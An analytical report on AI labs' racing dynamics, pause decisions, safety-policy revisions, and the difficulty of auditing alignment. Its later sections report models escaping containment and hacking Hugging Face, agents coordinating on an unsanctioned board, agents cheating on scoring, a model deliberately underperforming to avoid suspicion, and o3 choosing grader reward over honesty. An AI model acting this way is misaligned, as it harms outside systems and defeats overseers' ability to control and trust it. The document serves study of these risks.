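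The direction of the result holds under several changes. When Gan doubles the full-speed transition to 36 months, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%. But if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, labs would not settle on a 50% research share however little a head start was worth, because impatience and the hazard externality already push them beyond it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. The surveys did not ask respondents to assume a full-speed transition, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who shares the typical researcher's view should put less weight on the contest than Gan does in the main case.

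### When waiting makes things worse

Delay helps only if people learn something during it. Suppose that a system already in use carries a 1% hazard of catastrophe each month. Waiting a year then carries about an 11% chance of catastrophe. If researchers learn nothing in that year, the systems that follow are as dangerous as before, and the wait has only lengthened everyone's exposure. When Gan sets the growth of safety knowledge to zero, neither the racing labs nor labs under the common rule slow down.

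Even with steady learning, each month of delay adds some risk because it prolongs exposure to existing systems. At the racing pace, the knowledge gained in an extra month lowers the total hazard by 0.108, while the longer exposure raises it by 0.026. If the transition takes nine months instead of 18, the same danger is spread over less time, so the extra month of exposure raises the hazard by 0.064 and cancels more than half of the benefit.

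The formulas also imply that a pause can come too late. The table below shows the effect of a one-month pause at different points in Gan's main case, assuming safety research continues and computing power stays constant.

| Capability reached when the pause begins | Hazard removed by extra knowledge | Hazard added by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the transition | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Halfway | 0.09 | 0.05 |
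| Three-quarters of the way | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Three-quarters of the way through, the pause does more harm than good because the existing systems are so dangerous to keep running. Shutting those systems down too would avoid this, but a pause on training alone does not require it.

Lifland and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse. They care most about slowing down late, when going too fast is riskiest and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. They criticise fixed limits on research computing because most of the extra time these limits provide comes at low levels of capability, where it is least useful.

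Much of this disagreement is about the assumption, in Gan's main case, that researchers learn the same amount from a month of safety research at every stage. For the pause at the three-quarter mark to break even, they would have to learn a little over three times that amount per month. That is possible if stronger models are much better to study or can do much of the research.

### Whether researchers need stronger models to study

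Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, changed his mind about slowing down for this reason. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

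By September 2026 Amodei considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He thought that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. That summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could cause catastrophic damage.

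In Gan's terms, Amodei believes that the rate of learning was close to zero in 2023 and is now well above it. The comparison with bacteria seems too strong, because the boat-racing program that drove in circles was far simpler than any chatbot, yet it showed a failure that researchers still study in the latest models. But some questions do need a capable system, such as whether a model hides its intentions from overseers, which nobody can test until a model is able to do so.

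The trouble with this objection is that it applies to every new model. The next model will always be more informative than the present one, so a company that wants to build it can always call it a research tool. Whether research is a good reason to build it depends on how much researchers can still learn from the models they have. If Amodei is right that those models are a gold mine, researchers have plenty to do without a stronger one.

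Researchers also disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI's help. Amodei claimed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, not that it would make the risk very small, so both could be right. In Gan's main case, a delay of at most one year greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, from 75% to 47%, but that is still far from safe.

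### Computing power saved up during a slowdown

Another objection is that companies can keep buying chips during a slowdown. In Gan's model, labs that cut capability research from 50% to 25% of their computing power delay the end of the transition only from 18 months to about 22. They reach each later stage with more chips than they would have had at full speed, and the extra chips make up for much of the smaller share.

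Lifland's group estimates from its modelling that delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

A greater danger is that the slowdown ends suddenly. In Gan's model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing power used for capability research. If labs had followed the common rule and used 0.06% of their computing power for this research, then returned to 50%, they would be using about 830 times as much, and capability would rise about 29 times as fast. Gan assumes that the rule holds to the end, so the results do not include this jump. In practice, engineers would need time to put so many chips to work, but the increase could still be far larger than anything researchers had prepared for.

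Lifland and colleagues call unused computing power "dry tinder" and think it is a bigger problem for a long international agreement than for a short national slowdown, because more of it builds up. *AI 2040*, their scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapses.

The objection is strong against a slowdown that restricts only the use of chips and might end without warning. It is weaker if the agreement also limits how many chips companies install, or if labs increase their research gradually when the agreement ends. Researchers also keep what they learned during the slowdown, so if Gan's rate of learning is roughly right, a jump after three years of safety research would be far less dangerous than the same jump today.

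### Whether AI can speed up alignment research too

A faster race would matter less if AI sped up alignment research by the same amount. If AI doubled the speed of both capability and alignment research, researchers would have half as many months, but they would reach each level of capability with as much safety knowledge as before. If it doubled the speed of capability research alone, Gan's 18-month transition would take nine months and end with half as much safety knowledge, making each month with the most capable system about 2.2 times as dangerous.

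Evidence that capability research was speeding up grew stronger during 2026. In a May survey by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, compared with 1.3 times a year earlier. People often overestimate such gains. METR's staff, who knew of earlier findings of this overestimation, gave the lowest figures. In August, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, still thought AI's effect on the overall speed of AI progress was unclear.

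METR then investigated Anthropic from the inside. According to the summary of its November report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed that threshold.

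Alignment research has no comparable index of overall progress, so the best evidence comes from narrower experiments. Fist and Khan describe a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. The models and the researchers each had five to seven days.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger test on ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery of users and obeying harmful requests. For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small language model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see and build on each other's methods and scores.

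The AI agents reduced all ten faults, mostly without damaging the models' general abilities. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for reducing seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

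The comparison favours the agents because they could try repeatedly, while the human researchers had to submit their ideas without a chance to test and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, so some of its advantage was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get more chances at a lucky score, and others built training data to imitate the test or hid a step that broke the rules.

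People had already done part of the research before the agents started, by deciding which faults to look for and how to measure them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to recognise it. Present AI is best suited to running experiments, and he counts benchmark design as conceptual work. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, similarly separates tasks with a score that anyone can check from questions such as whether a safety method will still work on a smarter model. Agents could take over the scored tasks and leave people more time for these questions.

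Capability research has many more tasks that can be scored than alignment research does. A developer who wants a model to write better code can train it, test it and try again the same day. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may therefore be harder to accelerate than capabilities. Even Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced Chen and colleagues' results, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

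*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains how automated research could mislead people even if no AI was trying to sabotage it. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Developers train AI to produce work that human reviewers approve of, which on these tasks removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

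Combining many results adds another problem, because the studies may share the same error. Suppose five studies all find a system safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it may be as high as 10% if they all rely on the same assumption. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer who sees thousands of their studies may have trouble finding the one that the rest depend on.

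Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these faults too. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in a light-carrying aether for decades, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Physicists could safely wait for the correction, but an alignment team that wrongly judges a powerful system safe may learn of its error only after the system has caused a catastrophe.

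Automated alignment research can still be useful despite these arguments. Chen and colleagues' agents fixed real faults at a small fraction of the usual cost, and such help would let researchers make better use of the extra time in a slower race. But someone still has to choose what to measure and decide whether to believe the results, and for now that work goes only as fast as people can do it. A company racing a rival will be tempted to hand that work to the agents too.

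## What competition has done to companies' safety commitments

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety policies that describe which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. These policies allow a rough test of the racing models, because a company makes its promises before it knows how much of a burden they will be, and if the burden proves too great, it has to break them or rewrite them in public.

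### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was based on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

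Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception for rivals, which later became broader. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. This meant an ordinary competitor could trigger the exception just by being less careful. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

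Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It had once required its own future models to have security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing them, but this is now one of the recommendations. The company kept the safeguards it already had.

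### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and all of them end up worse off. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most reckless player determines how careful everyone is.

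Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats the sentence. The company therefore changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, and it gives no example of a careful developer that paused and fell behind.

It is also uncertain whether a pause by one company would make the world less safe. In Gan's model, when one lab slowed down, its rivals responded by slowing down too, which lowered the risk. But all the labs in the model are equally careful, while Anthropic assumes that the companies that carried on would be less careful than it is. If Anthropic is right, the benefit of a pause would be smaller and could disappear.

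Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave when it announced version 3.0. It also said that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

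Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company with no competitors would also have difficulty meeting those requirements.

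The timing suggests that Anthropic also replaced the old policy because keeping it was about to become expensive. Williams and Freund point out that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. According to the company's log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged two weeks before version 3.0 that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It also wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

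Competition is a large part of why a pause would have been damaging. Gan found that labs lose little by waiting if they all wait together, but a lab that waits alone can lose the lead. Competition is therefore a plausible cause of the change, but this does not show how much of the old policy would have survived without it.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors. The first two promises apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

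| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay as needed until it does |
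| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic does not promise any delay if a close rival has weak safeguards. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities is careful only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's first promise lasts only as long as its lead does. The company has more reasons to be careful than the teams in the model, including its customers and the law, and it has kept its basic safeguards whatever its rivals do. But this appendix is the clearest effect of competition on the policy, because a company with no rivals would have no use for it.

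These promises may already apply. Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had reached the doubling in the speed of progress that its policy describes. If so, the first promise would require the company to delay only if it had clear evidence that neither OpenAI nor Google was close behind. To keep the second, it would need to know how good its rivals' safeguards are, and they keep much of that information private.

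Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1, in April, made it explicit that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and the appendix now adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose when it removes material from the public copies of these reports. It also narrowed the requirement to share the complete text internally, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

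Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas publishing a report that calls the risk too high and releasing the model anyway would have less effect. They came to view version 3.0 more favourably after studying its new requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that explains why it decided to proceed and also covers some models it uses only internally. It must also publish safety goals and report on its progress towards them.

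They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Still, they thought Anthropic could have committed to more without waiting for its rivals. For example, it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required board approval before deploying a very capable model. They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports.

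One of these goals was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. So a company can meet a voluntary goal under competition. But this goal required staff and computing power and did not require Anthropic to hold back a model, which is harder to promise in a race.

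If rivals are the problem, the obvious remedy is regulation that binds them all, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had lobbied for it less than its own argument called for. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reported a stronger criticism from the physicist Max Tegmark, who accused AI companies of stalling regulation for years and so creating the race they now use as an excuse. This charge applies less to Anthropic than to the industry as a whole, because Anthropic has supported some transparency laws.

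### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, OpenAI made its safeguards conditional on its rivals' behaviour. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. But it adds that OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

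OpenAI attached four conditions. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

This is narrower than the exception in Anthropic's second version, which a rival could trigger before it had released anything. The public acknowledgement would also be valuable as a record of a company lowering its standards in response to a particular competitor. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little. Polborn's model supports that argument, but the argument fails if each dangerous system adds a risk of its own, and OpenAI itself decides which view is closer to the truth.

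OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* classified the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. OpenAI had already announced that it would revise the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, set out rules for each stage from research to public release, covering containment, alignment tests, monitoring and incident handling.

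The two companies have also changed how they test their models. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic said the short interval had made teams test often instead of thoroughly, though the change also looks like the kind a race would produce. The latest tests had been only three days late. OpenAI's 2025 update introduced more automated tests to keep up with frequent improvements to its models, alongside deeper reviews by experts. A press report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), described the purpose as speeding up product development. It is unclear from these changes whether the companies now examine each model less thoroughly. Automated tests can cover more cases in less time, but they find only what they were designed to measure.

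### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems and had reduced some safeguards to measure the full extent of that ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

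METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, another outside group, also concluded that the agents were seeking a higher score and had no longer-term scheme. The boat-racing program also pursued a higher score, but it had no ability to break into computers.

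None of these findings establishes that competition caused the attack. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run and test in which models could use tools. Being in a hurry could explain that gap, but so could misjudging where the danger was.

OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for its rivals to agree, which the simplest models of racing do not predict. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models that the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had better evidence of alignment.

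OpenAI reported that these precautions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. This is a direct measure of part of the alignment tax. A 20% tax on a whole project would fall within Dafoe's middling range of 10 to 100%, but OpenAI's figure covers only the monitored activity and leaves out other safety work.

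The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a shutdown mechanism had also failed. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Under OpenAI's November rules, frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

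A leading company can therefore pause alone, at least for about two weeks after a frightening incident. OpenAI did not obviously lose customers by pausing. Astra was on sale by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of the model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause of several months would be a much harder test, because rivals would have time to release something better.

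Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training, halting work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions during a British government security test. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had still maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. The two companies do not seem to have coordinated their pauses, but each lost less ground than it would have if the other had kept training at full speed.

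Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called these pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies should use the extra time to put in place the serious preventive controls he thought were still missing.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay, which the company announced on 30 November and may extend in January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

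Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumours of a technical breakthrough at the company were also circulating. The delay's benefit to safety may also be small. If Lifland and colleagues are right that delaying one training run by six weeks gains only a few days, the transfer of staff matters more than the delay.

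### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks that competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them. Recruitment is his main example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure.

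Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have them. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. The order of events does not prove that the other companies copied Anthropic, but the policies are similar enough that its example probably had some influence.

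Companies can copy a competitor's weaker safety commitments as easily as its stronger ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists promises to halt development among the features that companies' policies share. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now use Anthropic's example to weaken these promises without adopting the new reports Anthropic introduced. If a company did so, it would be hard to tell whether it was responding to competition or using Anthropic's example as an excuse.

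Amodei admits to a tension in his strategy, because a company that leads has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Others find the record more mixed. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic had cited safety when it held back its strongest model, but that it made a version of that model available just four days before it filed for a stock market listing.

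Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to improve their safeguards but also to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even Anthropic's safeguards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the improvement is worth the acceleration. He also notes that Amodei concedes in his essay that a company can still raise others' standards without being in first place, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

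*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that founding a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities hastened dangerous AI so much that none of the company's later work could make up for it. The essay is openly one-sided. Both its claim and Amodei's claim that the company has lowered the total risk depend on how quickly OpenAI, Google and others would have advanced AI if Anthropic had never existed, which nobody can observe.

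Some employees have decided that they can do more good outside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. These departures show that some well-informed people had lost confidence in their employers, but they do not show that competition caused what those people saw.

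On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged everyone who puts safety first to leave the frontier companies. Amodei's strategy relies on the same scarce people. He wants them to reward the more careful company by joining it, which works only if the companies differ enough to matter. If all the companies fall far short, as Mowshowitz believes, refusing to work for any of them sends a clearer message. But unless many people leave together, the companies can replace them, and the least worried staff will be left to decide whether a model is safe.

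## Why rules are hard to write when alignment cannot be measured

A law that bound every developer would remove the usual excuse for weak safety commitments, which is that rivals are less careful. But a law is enforceable only if someone can check whether it has been broken. Police can enforce a speed limit because they can measure a car's speed. To enforce a ban on misaligned AI, a regulator would have to measure alignment, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

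Legislators can instead base rules on things that are easier to measure. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulating frontier developers, would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An auditor could check these conditions against a company's records. The conditions identify companies worth watching, but a company can meet them whether its models are safe or dangerous.

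### Testing what a system can do and what it would do

To find out whether a system can break into a computer network, testers build a network and ask the system to break in. One success is enough to show the ability, because the claim is only that the system can do this at least some of the time.

Calling a system aligned is a claim about how it would behave in every situation it meets, including ones nobody has thought of. No number of good actions can prove that claim, though a single bad one can refute it. Suppose a system behaves well in 1,000 trials. If it misbehaved in 0.3% of cases, its chance of passing them all would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. At a rate just under that, a system that handles a million tasks a day would still misbehave almost 3,000 times daily.

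Even this calculation is valid only if the trials are a random sample of real use. Researchers worry most about situations in which a system could do great harm without anyone noticing in time. Testers can't safely create real situations of this kind, and a capable system may recognise a simulated one.

Capability can also be hard to measure, because safety rules often depend on what a system cannot do. A system that fails at a break-in during testing may only have had poor instructions or too little time, or it may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Still, testers who doubt a failed result can give the system better tools and more time. More effort does not help as much with alignment,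 because a more elaborate test does not necessarily imitate real life more convincingly.

### How much a passed audit is worth

An imperfect audit can still be useful, and we can calculate how useful with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 20% of systems are misaligned. An audit catches 80% of the misaligned systems and wrongly fails 10% of the aligned ones. The chance that a system is misaligned, given that it has passed, is

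(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76,

or about 5%. Now suppose that half of the misaligned systems recognise the audit and behave well until it is over. The audit then catches only 40% of misaligned systems, and a system that passes has a 14% chance of being misaligned.

| Out of 1,000 systems | Audit catches 80% | Audit catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems that pass | 40 | 120 |
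| Aligned systems that pass | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a system that passes is misaligned | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Chance that a system that fails is misaligned | 67% | 50% |

Repeating the audit helps only if it makes different mistakes each time. If the better audit's mistakes are independent, a system that passes it twice has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. But if 100 of the 200 misaligned systems recognise every audit, a second round lowers that chance only from 14.3% to 13.8%. A third round raises it to 14.7%, because each round wrongly rejects some aligned systems while those 100 always pass.

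A regulator who wanted the chance of misalignment to be below 1% after a system passes a single audit would need the audit to catch more than 96% of misaligned systems. It would be hard to know whether an audit was that good, because researchers can measure its catch rate only on systems already known to be misaligned. They can train some deliberately, but an audit that catches those may miss a fault that arose by accident.

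### Training that teaches models to please their grader

The halved catch rate is hypothetical, but ordinary training can produce the behaviour behind it. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often scores the model's attempts. The model may learn to do what its users want or to do what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

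*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model was following its grader or its users by changing what it believed about them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of fictional documents, such as company memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy used the style it believed the grader rewarded, the model was following the grader rather than its users or its own taste.

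The researchers could have stated these preferences in the instructions for each task, but a model might have disbelieved the instructions or guessed that it was being tested. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

The team then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. In the documents, the grader rewarded one choice and OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

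| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When o3 believed that honesty was rewarded, it broke fewer promises late in training than early on, but when it believed the opposite, it broke more than twice as many. A regulator who tested it only under the first belief would wrongly conclude that training had made it more honest. An audit could easily make this mistake, because a model can usually guess that an alignment test rewards good behaviour.

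Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the effect. Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the one trained to cheat shifted by 86.

These results do not show how often a finished product behaves this way, because the o3 versions had not received the safety training companies normally add before release, and most of the tasks involved code. But safety training may not remove the problem, because it also rewards a model for satisfying a grader. A model that already aims for high scores can do well in safety training by learning which answers the grader rewards.

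Newer models are also harder to test. Højmark and colleagues describe how GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and the users wanted different things, took the conflict for a test, and submitted the code that users would prefer. They also collected evidence from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the instructions did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A Claude Mythos model that had obtained the answers to a task deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model wrote this reason down, but an inspector who relies on written reasoning would miss the cases in which a model doesn't.

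### What outside reviewers can establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what an outside audit can currently achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models it had on 15 July was unlikely. The first of its eight main claims was that these models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around the company's oversight undetected. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because if a model cannot hide serious misbehaviour, finding none is good evidence that there is little. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believed.

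METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

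The argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe becomes less convincing as models improve, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the methods that Jurkovic and colleagues doubt. Their review also appeared three months after the date it covered, a long time at the current speed of development.

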